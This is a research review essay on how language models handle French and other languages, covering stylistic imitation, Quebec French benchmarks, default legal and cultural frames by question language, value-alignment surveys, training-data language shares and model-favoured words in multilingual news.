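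Which model imitates best also depends on the test. Mistral Large did best on Proust with both the first classifier and the embedding comparison. GPT-4o did best on Céline and Yourcenar in the embedding comparison, but had the lowest overall score with the first classifier. All three models date from 2024.

### English, Czech and the missing base models

Both French studies tested only assistants, so they can't show whether alignment training narrowed the range of styles or whether the models never learned that range. The best evidence on this comes from English and Czech. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models continue real texts from their first 500 words, then compared the results with what the human writers had written next. They used 500 English texts and 676 Czech texts from many genres, including news and fiction.

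They measured style with a method that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts dozens of grammatical features in each text and groups those that tend to occur together into a few dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both contribute to a "narrative" dimension. The English version has 67 features in six dimensions, and the Czech version has 137 in eight.

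Even one author's style drifts over the course of a text. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's average shift on a dimension *d* by the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the real texts, and combined the dimensions into one score *B*:

$$b_d=\frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(i_d)},\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

Here Δ*v* is the gap between the real continuation and the model's, and *i* is the gap between the two halves of the real text. A higher *B* means the model's style is further from the human one.

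In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters matched the human texts most closely. Its overall shift in style was about as large as that between two halves of a human text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on a dimension where most assistants failed. The assistants tended to drift in the same directions, for example from an involved, conversational style towards an informational one. When continuing a memoir about hope, the base Llama model kept the author's plain voice, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

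Instruction training didn't always flatten the differences between genres. When Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, the chat version's fiction was even further from informational writing than the other version's, while news and academic texts barely changed. With the assistant version of Llama 3.1, however, a group of different texts scored almost the same on two dimensions. The long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023 also moved GPT-3.5's English well away from the human texts, but temperature made no systematic difference.

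The comparison between base models and assistants isn't quite even. The base models continued the text, but the assistants were told to match its style and write at least five thousand words, and the length requirement may have changed how they wrote.

Results were much worse in Czech. The best score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about the same as the worst scores in English. Some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions, which never happened in English. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a sum over eight dimensions tends to be larger than a sum over six, and a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. I estimate that these two differences alone would make a Czech score about a third higher for the same typical shift, which is too little to explain the gap between the languages.

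Czech also had no working base model for comparison, because davinci-002 and both versions of Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable Czech text. The only candidate was a version of GPT-3.5 that had already been through alignment training, so the poor Czech results could come from scarce training text, alignment training or both.

French is probably somewhere between Czech and English. Milička and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3's training text was 93% English and 1.8% French, the second-largest share, and that every language other than English, French and German made up less than 1%. Some base models, such as Gaperon's, write fluent French, so researchers could run this test in French and separate the two causes. The models in the Czech and English test are also not recent. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) lists versions released between mid-2023 and February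 2025.

### Quebec French and other regional varieties

The best-studied regional variety of French is that of Quebec, where the concern about AI is partly political. *L’IA face à la diversité linguistique et culturelle* (2026), a briefing from Obvia, a Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, reports on a meeting of experts in December 2025. It gives the example of an autocorrect program that changes *je suis tanné* ("I'm fed up") to *talentueux* ("talented"), and says that chatbots often misunderstand requests in Quebec French. Some experts recommend smaller models adapted to Quebec. The briefing contains examples and expert opinion but doesn't measure how well any model handles Quebec French.

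Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France, asking them to pick the right meaning of each from ten options. One Quebec expression is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", which means "brace yourself". Of the models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 did better on those from Quebec, and 28 showed no significant difference. Nearly all of the 10 that did better on Quebec expressions were bad at both sets, scoring below 20% even on those from Quebec.

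Commercial models averaged 83% on the Quebec expressions, compared with 35% for open models, even excluding the weakest. The strongest models had a smaller gap between their scores on Quebec expressions and on expressions from France, but most of them still did slightly better on the latter. Fine-tuning a model on French didn't help, which the researchers attribute to the training data being from France or machine-translated from English.

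The size of the gap is uncertain. Beauchemin and colleagues took most of the expressions from dictionaries and had no human scores for comparison, so some of the Quebec expressions may be obscure even in Quebec. They also used OpenAI models to write the wrong answers, which might make the test easier for OpenAI's models. Commercial models may also have been trained on the online sources of the expressions.

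In a newer test, *QFrBLiMa*, Chaoui and Khoury (2026) look at everyday and technical vocabulary. They used the official Quebec terminology database to find 241 pairs of terms with the same meaning, one typical of Quebec and one of France, such as *casse-tête* and *puzzle* for a jigsaw puzzle. They wrote five sentences for each pair and asked eight models which version was more typical of Quebec French. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times.

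Gemini 3.8 Flash got 93.5% of the pairs right, Claude Opus 4.8 about 76% and GPT-5.4 about 67%. Three small open models, Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse, got between 7% and 12%, mainly because they chose the first sentence more than 80% of the time regardless of content. They usually identified the words that distinguished the two sentences. Qwen3 identified both regional terms in 87% of its answers, but chose the right sentence in only 49% of those. It could identify *casse-tête* and *puzzle* as the difference, but not tell which was the Quebec term.

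Official terminology differs from ordinary speech, and some of the hardest items were specialist senses that few people would know, such as *pomme de terre* (normally "potato") as the name of a wild berry. Chaoui and Khoury also wrote the sentences themselves, and nobody else checked that they sounded natural.

The larger limitation is that neither test asks a model to write anything. Gemini can identify *casse-tête* as a Quebec word when a question is about Quebec French, but it might still write *puzzle* for a user in Montreal who hasn't mentioned where they live. Recognising a variety is probably necessary for writing it, so the weak models' scores suggest they would write regional French poorly too. The strong models' scores don't show which variety they write by default.

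Using a classifier that distinguishes between texts from Quebec and France could be a misleading way to test whether models write regional French. Chaoui and Khoury trained five such classifiers on about 750,000 samples. Each scored above 95% on new samples from the same sources, but below 60% on the individual sentences in their benchmark. The classifiers may have learned the subjects and sources of the texts more than the regional vocabulary. A classifier like that could label a model's text Quebec French because it mentions Montreal.

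There is less evidence on other varieties of French. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test about the 13 regions of mainland France, with 220 of its 3,132 questions on regional words, expressions and usage. Across the whole test, models knew some regions much better than others. Chaoui and Khoury cite FreCDo, a 2023 text collection that separates Belgian, Canadian, Swiss and Metropolitan French, but its purpose is to identify a text's origin. *Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, groups Belgian, Swiss and German speakers of French together because there were too few recordings to separate them, and it has a single category for all of Africa. Researchers would need better data on these varieties to tell whether models are flattening them.

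Research on other languages suggests that results for Quebec French may not apply to other regional varieties. Beauchemin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Kantharuban and colleagues tested models on dialects of 13 languages, including Spanish, Portuguese and German. Models did worse on the less prestigious dialects, but the size of the gap varied widely. They did better on dialects closer in vocabulary to the standard and on those whose speakers had higher incomes. If the same holds for French, models may handle many African varieties worse than they handle Quebec French.

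### "Smooth" French and anglicisms

French linguists have described machine-written French in the press, mostly from their own reading. In *Ouroboros linguistique*, a *Le Figaro* article, Ferrier (2026) reports that company blogs and marketing pages are filling up with language the reporter calls *étrangement lisse*, "strangely smooth". The linguist Guillaume Desagulier told Ferrier that such texts have a recognisable style, contain no mistakes, and overuse words such as *crucial*, *fascinant*, *essentiel* and *nuancé*. He argues that mistakes and variations are a sign of a healthy language. The article gives no counts to support any of these claims.

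Some of this fits the measurements. Labbé and colleagues found *essentiel* twice as often in ChatGPT's speeches as in the presidents', although that rests on about twenty uses in each set. Their sentence lengths fit "smooth" better, since ChatGPT's sentences had nearly the same average length as the presidents' but varied less. Neither result shows that French people now write more smoothly. Showing that would require counts of published text over time, such as Juzek's of French news.

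Lucas Ondel Yang, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, warned Ferrier that more and more texts will share a style if nobody intervenes. He also thinks that people still filter what models produce, which preserves some variety, and that the growing number of models makes typical phrases harder to spot. If Davey and colleagues are right that switching models recovers about half of the missing variety, more models would help only partly. The historian Achille Mbembe makes a broader judgement about the purpose of language, which word counts can't test. In *La langue française à l’ère de l’automatisation intégrale* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Le Grand Continent*, he argues that the easy multilingualism of automated text, which large companies increasingly shape, doesn't enrich people's relationship with the world.

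Another common worry is anglicisms, which can be borrowed words, such as *process* for *processus*, or French words arranged as they would be in English, a form of translationese. The evidence so far mostly concerns the second kind, and Guo and colleagues found only a weak English influence of this sort in French. Neither Desagulier nor Ondel Yang mentions anglicisms in Ferrier's article, and Labbé and colleagues didn't count borrowed words. The presidents also use *défi*, which the models use often, and *relever un défi* is ordinary French, though the word may look like a translation of "challenge".

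Quebec French often avoids English words that France has adopted. A model that writes Parisian French for a reader in Quebec would use the anglicism *puzzle* instead of the local *casse-tête*, even though it wasn't translating from English.

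## Whose country, law and values a non-English answer assumes

A model can assume the wrong country's law, institutions or values as well as its vocabulary. Someone in Montreal, Brussels or Dakar who asks in French how to contest a dismissal needs the law of Quebec, Belgium or Senegal, and an answer based on another country's law doesn't help them, even if its French is good. If the question names no country, the model can ask which one applies, answer in general terms or assume one. The country, law, institutions or values it assumes are its default frame.

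Answers in English can also assume the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. They study whether the language of a question determines which country's rules the answer uses.

### Sixty topics with no country named

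Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short topics in law and public administration, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They left out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher prepared matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four of the seven models came from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

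Each model answered every topic in both languages under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model wrote each answer, recorded the country whose system it described. An answer that mentioned the IRS counted as American even if it never named the United States. Answers that compared countries without settling on one, or kept to general principles, went into separate categories. A second person recoded 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

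The table combines the figures for all seven models, as percentages of the 420 answers in each column. It leaves out the "helpful" condition, in which the models were about as likely to commit to one country as they were with no instruction.

| System the answer describes | English, no instruction | Chinese, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
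| United States | 23.6 | 1.0 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| China | 3.6 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 53.3 |
| Another single jurisdiction | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Several compared | 46.2 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General principles only | 25.5 | 35.5 | 8.3 | 42.9 |

The language of the question mattered far more than the nationality of the company. With no instruction, the American models described the Chinese system in 42.9% of their Chinese answers and 0.4% of their English ones. The Chinese models, when they had to give one answer in English, chose the American system 81.1% of the time. The effect went in the same direction for all seven models under all three conditions. Its size is less certain because seven models are a small sample. The American models' 42.5-point gap with no instruction has a 95% interval of 17 to 65 points.

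Answers to English questions were less tied to one country than answers to Chinese ones. Nearly half of the English answers compared several countries, which at least shows the reader that rules differ. Only an eighth of the Chinese answers did so, and half described only the Chinese system. A Chinese speaker in Toronto is therefore more likely than an English speaker there to get a single country's rules, most likely China's. Very few Chinese answers described a single system other than the Chinese or American one, so they seem to have rarely given only the rules of Singapore, where Chinese is also an official language.

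These topics are bare noun phrases, and real users reveal more about themselves. Consumer apps may also give the model a user's rough location. Each model answered each topic only once per condition, at a low temperature. The Chinese wording may also have pointed to mainland China, because it uses simplified characters, which Taiwan doesn't, and one topic contains *xingzheng fuyi*, the mainland's legal name for administrative reconsideration. Wang and Suresh accept that translated wording may explain some of the effect and don't claim that language alone causes it. A French version would need similar care, because *le SMIC* is specifically France's minimum wage and a neutral question would have to ask about *le salaire minimum*.

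### What French questions probably yield

Wang and Suresh didn't test French, which they list among the languages to study next. Their audit therefore doesn't show how often models answer questions in French using the law of France, Canada, Belgium, Senegal or the United States. Their Chinese results suggest that American law is an unlikely default. French law is a better guess, since France probably produces most of the French text online about taxes, dismissals and pensions.

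But French is spread over more countries than Chinese. The French AI safety institute, in its chapter of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), counts 27 countries where French is an official language and more than 300 million speakers, about 80 million of them native. A model trained on text from many of these countries might compare them, as models often do in English, or it might treat France as the norm, as it might have treated China for Chinese.

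A small test in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) favours the second possibility. The researchers gave a model prompts that named no culture, in Haitian Creole and in French translation, and looked for local dishes, bands and places in its answers. The model's French text was more specific and varied about France than its Creole text was about Haiti. In Creole it often used the French forms of Haitian place names. The result is only suggestive, because ChatGPT drew up the reference lists of French dishes and bands, so the score partly measures whether two models name the same things. The French test also looked only for the culture of France, so it does not show how well the model would serve a Haitian who writes in French.

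If answers in French assume France by default, the variety lost would mostly be the differences among French-speaking countries. That default would fit the finding by Beauchemin and colleagues that most models interpret expressions from France more accurately than expressions from Quebec. Readers in Senegal would more easily notice an answer that assumed the United States, since few would mistake the IRS for their own tax office. They might not notice an answer that described French institutions, because these often have names similar to Senegalese ones.

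### Advice in six languages

Law is an unusual case because nobody can describe an unemployment scheme in detail without choosing a country. Most requests for advice don't require that choice. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used a large collection of real chats to write 20 questions, without cultural cues, about health, business, education and similar subjects. They asked five open models these questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, and collected ten answers to each question in each language.

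To find out which culture each answer drew on, Jain and Chopra translated the answers into English and asked another model, Cohere's Command A, to label each one as Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. Command A assigned most answers to the culture associated with their original language. Because it read them all in English, Jain and Chopra conclude that the models had used different cultural context in each language.

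That conclusion is probably right, but the test exaggerates the effect. The judge had to pick one of six cultures, which matched the six languages, and the description of the test mentions no option for answers with no cultural content. The judge may also have recognised traces of the original language in the translation rather than the culture. An answer about sleeping better could count as Indian because its English read like translated Hindi. Counting concrete references, such as currencies, schools and foods, would have been a safer test.

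Jain and Chopra also had the judge score the quality of the original answers out of five. Every model scored best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi, they translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher. So a Hindi speaker may get advice that fits India better but is lower in quality. The study didn't include French, and all five models were small or medium-sized.

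Models don't reliably assume a local context in every language. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, describes a 2024 study in which Naous and colleagues asked models to complete Arabic sentences about food, drink or people's names. The models, including those built specifically for Arabic, supplied Western items disproportionately often. A model may cite the right country's labour code in Arabic and still give a character in an Arabic story a Western drink.

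### Values, and whether France appears in the surveys

Values are harder to observe than laws, so researchers usually compare models' answers with opinion surveys. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers' values more closely. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three generations of OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English.

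They asked the model to imagine a survey of random people on some topic and write down the responses, because models asked for their own opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they see. A prompt in Danish named no country, so the language was the model's only clue to whose answers it should imagine. For each topic they calculated the share of imaginary respondents in favour, then compared these shares with the real ones from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international surveys. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the topics by popularity exactly as the real population does and around 0 if the order is random.

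Even the best scores were only about 0.4. By a similar measure, most pairs of countries in the surveys score between 0.7 and 0.95 with each other, so the models' simulated Danes resembled real Danes less than most foreigners do. Much of this gap is noise. The models gave quite different results when Rystrøm and colleagues reworded the prompt, and a model's consistency predicted its score better than its skill in the language did.

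Models with better language skills matched local values more closely only in some cases. Among the Gemma models, higher scores on language tests went with a closer match in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched Dutch values less closely. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability helps up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more.

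Rystrøm and colleagues also compared each model's agreement with local respondents and with Americans. They had chosen Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's values come from its pretraining text, and American values if they come from alignment training, which is mostly in English. Five of the six models were closer to Americans in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese, which doesn't fit either prediction neatly. Real populations also resemble one another so closely on this measure that small errors could change which one a model seems closer to. Portuguese is probably the best guide to French, since both are large languages shared by several countries, but one language is weak evidence.

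In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models on 63 survey questions in eleven languages. French wasn't one of them, although the models included Mistral Large, from a French company. The models had to reply with a number on a scale. Each question came in four versions:

- in the local language, with no further instruction
- in the local language, with a request to answer as a human would
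- in the local language, with a request to answer as, say, a Turkish person
- in English, with the same request to answer as a Turkish person

Twelve runs of every version gave 332,640 responses. Changing the language changed the answers, but telling the model which nationality to adopt did more to bring them close to the real population's. Doing both was no better than naming the nationality in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from America, Europe and China behaved much alike, answering most questions near the neutral point but expressing progressive views on some subjects, such as social tolerance.

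This differs from the usual view that models express American values in every language, since Japan and Germany are not Anglophone. But a model that keeps choosing the middle of the scale will look closest to whichever countries have averages near the middle, so its closeness to the Netherlands doesn't necessarily mean that it learned Dutch values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared ten models with 20 countries on one of the same questionnaires. According to Zaghouani, it also found that the models converged on moderate answers, but the United States was the best match, even for models from elsewhere. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise reports that American values persist in Chinese-made models.

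French people are mostly missing from this work, partly because France didn't take part in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. The most recent comparison with French prompts, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), matches them with Canadian respondents. It put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Some prompts gave only the language. Others also named the country, and either said the user was from there, asked the model to imitate someone from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards the answers people there gave.

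*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 3,000 adults, recruited by YouGov, in each of five countries, including France. The French participants read questions in French, each with four answers that differed in values, such as how individualist they were. The survey measures what French people want from a model. To measure what a model assumes about them, researchers would have to compare its answers with opinion data from France, which the European Values Study has collected.

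Together, the legal and survey results suggest that a model can change which country it assumes without changing the values it applies. A French answer could cite the right French statute and still judge a family quarrel much as the same model would in English or Chinese. Word counts and legal audits would both miss this similarity.

### Cultural questions in the original language and in English

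*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a test by Alibaba and several universities, provides evidence that models don't simply think in English and translate. If they did, they should answer cultural questions at least as well in English as in any other language. The test has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. Answering one might mean working out which festival falls in late August in China, recalling what different flowers symbolise and choosing a suitable bouquet. The languages include Arabic, Bengali, Serbian and Spanish, but not French.

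The best of 15 configurations, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly. When Lin and colleagues gave it the same questions in English translation, it got 36.4% right. They think the original language reflects the cultural setting and translation loses some of it.

The gap would probably have been wider on an unfiltered set of questions, which makes it more convincing. The researchers removed every question that all 15 configurations had answered correctly in the original language, and this took away some of Gemini's successes in the original languages.

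The reason for the gap is less clear. The writers were told to leave out explicit hints about the country, because real users seldom state it, and to let the wording and local references imply it. A question in Vietnamese about a wedding gift strongly implies that the wedding is in Vietnam, while the English version doesn't. So the model may have just as much information about Vietnam in English but fail to infer that the question concerns it. In that case, the CulturALL results confirm the pattern in the legal audit, with language serving as a clue to the country. An English version that named the country would separate the two explanations, but Lin and colleagues don't report one. Web search may also contribute to the gap, because a model working from a Vietnamese question may find Vietnamese pages. Lin and colleagues ran the English comparison on only this configuration, and search alone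 raised its score by 6.6 points.

Other work suggests that models have local knowledge they don't always use. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages, but adapt their answers to the local culture much better when the prompt states the cultural context. Prompting in the local language doesn't always make this knowledge easier to reach. Zaghouani cites a finding that models handle Arab cultural items less well than Western ones, and that this gap is larger in Arabic than in English.

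### How much of the training text is English

The usual explanation for foreign assumptions is that models are trained mostly on English text. Few companies publish how much of each language their training data contains, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. A model trained mostly on English should write mostly in English, so they had base models write 100,000 texts without a prompt and used a program to identify the language of each. They compared the mix of languages with that of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

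| Source | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sample) | 43.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 0.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The web has about eight English pages for each French one. Llama 3.1's output had several hundred English texts for each French one, and even Gemma 3's had 47. The Llama 3.1 estimate agrees with Meta's statement that 8% of the training text was not English. For Llama 2, whose proportions Meta published, the method put the languages in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. That check tests the order more than the exact shares, so the small French percentages are rough. Takase and Honda also used small versions of each model, and larger versions may have had a different mix.

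A small share of French in the training text would limit what a model knows about French-speaking countries. Takase and Honda tested this link in Japanese. Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters whose training text was an estimated 21% Japanese, got 52.0% on a test of Japanese general knowledge. The assistant version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters got 26.8%, although it was better at school mathematics in both English and Japanese. Across many models, scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain. Computation used on other languages made little difference. The trend is loose, explaining 57% of the variation, but it suggests that more English text won't teach a model much about Dakar or Liège.

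The share of English in the training text explains default frames poorly, though. Llama 3.1, which is in both studies, was trained on text that was about 92% English and less than 3% Chinese, yet the American system appeared in only 2.2% of its Chinese answers about law and administration. When a model predicts the next word of a Chinese text, it relies mostly on patterns from other Chinese texts, however few they are, and those about pensions are mostly about Chinese pensions.

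When asked for one answer, the seven models described the American system in 74.5% of English answers and 2.4% of Chinese ones. Even if all of those Chinese answers came from English habits, the models would have fallen back on those habits for only about 3% of the Chinese questions (roughly 2.4 divided by 74.5). They could do so much more often on questions about values, or in small languages with too little text of their own.

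### English inside the model

Some researchers propose a more direct route, in which a model turns every question into something like English, works out an answer in that form and translates it. Schut and colleagues found the English word for *lac* ("lake") inside a model that was writing French, but Bayazit and colleagues found that such results depend on the probe used.

In a behavioural test, Takase and Honda gave models school mathematics problems in eleven languages and prompted them to reason in English, Chinese or Japanese. On the French problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.0% when it reasoned in French and 71.2% when it reasoned in English, and Gemma 3 improved from 80.4% to 85.6%. But Qwen 2.5, which was trained on a good deal of Chinese, scored 82.0% when it reasoned in Chinese and 74.8% in English. LLM-jp, trained heavily on Japanese, did best on the French problems when it reasoned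 in Japanese. Models seem to reason best in a language they were trained on heavily, which for most of them is English.

None of these experiments recorded which country an answer assumed, and neither arithmetic nor the meaning of "lake" depends on the country. A model could pass through an internal state resembling "lawyer" before producing *avocat* and still cite the French labour code. In the legal audit, the seven models rarely answered Chinese questions with American law, whatever their internal states. To test whether English-like states affect the country or values an answer assumes, researchers would have to alter those states while a model answers a French question and see whether those assumptions change.

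An English pivot is more plausible as an explanation for the similar values that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found, because a question about obedience in children doesn't involve an institution that would tie it to a particular place. But alignment training could also explain the similarity. Wang and Suresh point to preference data that mostly American teams write or label, which might give every assistant the same cautious, tolerant tone. All ten models in the survey comparison had been through alignment training. Running the same questions on base models would help separate the two explanations, since an English pivot formed in pretraining should already affect their answers.

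## The same favoured words in the news of 34 languages

Juzek searched published news in 34 languages, including French, for words that models favour, whereas the experiments on style, law and values examined text that models wrote for researchers.

### Finishing a journalist's sentence

For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from the WMT News Crawl, a public collection of text from online newspapers. The sentences dated from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Juzek cut each one near the middle and gave the first half to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with an instruction in the same language to continue the news text, so that each sentence had both the journalist's ending and the model's.

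An invented French sentence begins *Le maire a présenté mardi soir aux parents d'élèves un plan de rénovation* ("On Tuesday evening the mayor presented parents with a renovation plan"). The journalist ends it with *qui coûtera deux millions d'euros* ("which will cost two million euros"), while the model might continue *en insistant sur la nécessité d'un cadre innovant* ("stressing the need for an innovative setting"). Both endings are on the same topic, which removes a common source of error in such comparisons.

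Software reduced each word to its dictionary form and labelled its part of speech. Juzek then counted the endings in which a word *w* occurred at least once within a window of 12 tokens. The fixed window stops long endings from counting for more than short ones. If *c*(*w*) is that count and *N* the number of endings, the word's prevalence is

$$\ell(w)=\frac{c(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N+1}$$

and its log prevalence ratio compares the model (*M*) with the humans (*H*):

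$$\mathrm{LPR}(w)=\log\frac{\ell_M(w)}{\ell_H(w)}$$

In English, *emphasize* appeared in 16 of the journalists' endings and 5,180 of the model's. The *N* + 1 cancels out, which leaves 5,180.5 divided by 16.5, or about 314. The word's score is the natural logarithm of 314, which is 5.75. A word that the journalists and the model use equally often scores 0.

The added half avoids a division by zero when no journalist in the sample used a word, but it also makes the scores of such words less reliable. The model used French *captiver* ("to captivate") 139 times and the journalists never used it, so its score is the logarithm of 139.5/0.5, or 5.63. A single human use would have lowered the score to 4.53. Juzek ignored words that the model used fewer than 20 times.

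These are the ten French nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with the highest scores:

| French word | Meaning | Journalists' endings | Model's endings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *captiver* | to captivate | 0 | 139 | 5.63 |
| *accru* | increased | 0 | 34 | 4.23 |
| *géopolitique* | geopolitical | 4 | 275 | 4.11 |
| *habilement* | skilfully | 1 | 84 | 4.03 |
| *impartialité* | impartiality | 0 | 24 | 3.89 |
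| *dualité* | duality | 0 | 22 | 3.81 |
| *poignant* | moving | 1 | 64 | 3.76 |
| *compromettant* | compromising | 0 | 21 | 3.76 |
| *réévaluation* | reassessment | 0 | 21 | 3.76 |
| *palpable* | palpable | 3 | 129 | 3.61 |

They include none of the words that Guillaume Desagulier listed for *Le Figaro* (*crucial*, *fascinant*, *essentiel*, *nuancé*). A ratio favours words that journalists hardly ever use, while a French reader is more likely to notice a common word that has become somewhat more common. Fewer than 1% of the model's French endings contain any of the ten words, whereas 5% of its English endings contain *emphasize*.

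Some entries are probably software errors. *Accru* and *compromettant* are listed as verbs, but they are participles that the software should have reduced to *accroître* and *compromettre*. The Spanish list has more apparent errors, including the plurals *empresas* ("companies") and *estudios* ("studies"), which are listed as never appearing in the human-written text. Spanish journalists do write about companies, so the software must usually have recorded the word under its singular. Juzek acknowledges occasional inconsistencies of this kind.

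The task may also inflate the scores. A journalist who has reported on the mayor's plan knows what it costs, but the model has only half a sentence and no facts to add, so a remark about why the plan matters is a safe way to finish. If someone gave an assistant their notes and asked for an article, the notes would supply the missing facts, and the article would probably contain fewer such remarks.

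### Emphasis, importance and innovation

Juzek noticed that the lists for different languages resembled one another, and searched the 200 highest-scoring words in each for three kinds of words that language models favour in English. Verbs of emphasis appeared in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18.

| Concept | French | German | Spanish | Italian |
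|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasise | *insister*, *marquer* | *betonen*, *hervorheben* | *enfatizar*, *destacar*, *subrayar*, *realzar* | *sottolineare*, *evidenziare* |
| Importance | *importance*, *nécessité* | *Bedeutung*, *Notwendigkeit*, *Dringlichkeit* | *importancia* | *importanza* |
| Innovative | *innovant* | *innovativ*, *modern* | *innovador* | *innovativo* |

The French matches are loose. *Marquer* usually means "to mark", and *souligner*, the nearest equivalent of "emphasise", is missing. French journalists often introduce quotations with *souligner*, which may have kept the model's ratio low even if the model uses the verb a lot.

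This search began with English concepts, so it couldn't find a preference that the model has in French and Italian but not in English. It also had no baseline for how many languages would share three concepts picked at random. In a second test, which did have a random baseline, Juzek took each of the 20 top English words and found the closest match by embedding among the top 200 words of every other language. The average similarity was 0.730, compared with 0.668 for random English words of the same parts of speech. The difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006), but it is modest, and the embeddings are imprecise. They put English *emphasize* closer to Dutch *afwerken* ("to finish") than to *beklemtonen* ("to emphasise").

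All of this text came from one model. Juzek suggests that its word preferences may carry over between languages because it was aligned once for all of them, learned mostly from English, and represents different languages in a shared space. The convergence is therefore between, for example, the model's French and its German, and Juzek says it doesn't imply that the languages themselves are already growing more alike.

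The list also depends on the model. In English, the word rankings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 with GPT-4.1-mini's. Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 for Google's Gemini. Someone who drafts in Gemini probably picks up a partly different set of words, so the list is less universal than the number of languages suggests.

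### Published news before and after ChatGPT

Juzek next took the 20 highest-scoring words in each language and compared their combined frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, using 7.1 billion tokens in all. Juzek did the same for 20 comparison words in each language, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often. The favoured words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight. Across all 34 languages, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of the comparison words fell by 4.5%. The rise was largest in Romanian (88.9%), followed by German (70.8%) and Czech (49.7%), and in English it was 25.5%.

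The result survives several changes to the lists, although the gap varies:

| Words counted in each language | Favoured words | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | +15.1% | −4.5% |
| The same, with comparison words of matching part of speech | +15.1% | −2.5% |
| Top 20 words of any kind | +10.4% | +0.6% |
| Top 50 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | +9.9% | −3.5% |

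The change was statistically significant in every language, including those where the words became less common, but with billions of tokens almost any difference is significant. The number of languages where the words became more common is more informative. If rises and falls were equally likely, 26 or more of the 34 languages would show a rise about 0.15% of the time. This assumes that the languages are independent, which isn't quite true because the same world events appear in the news in all of them.

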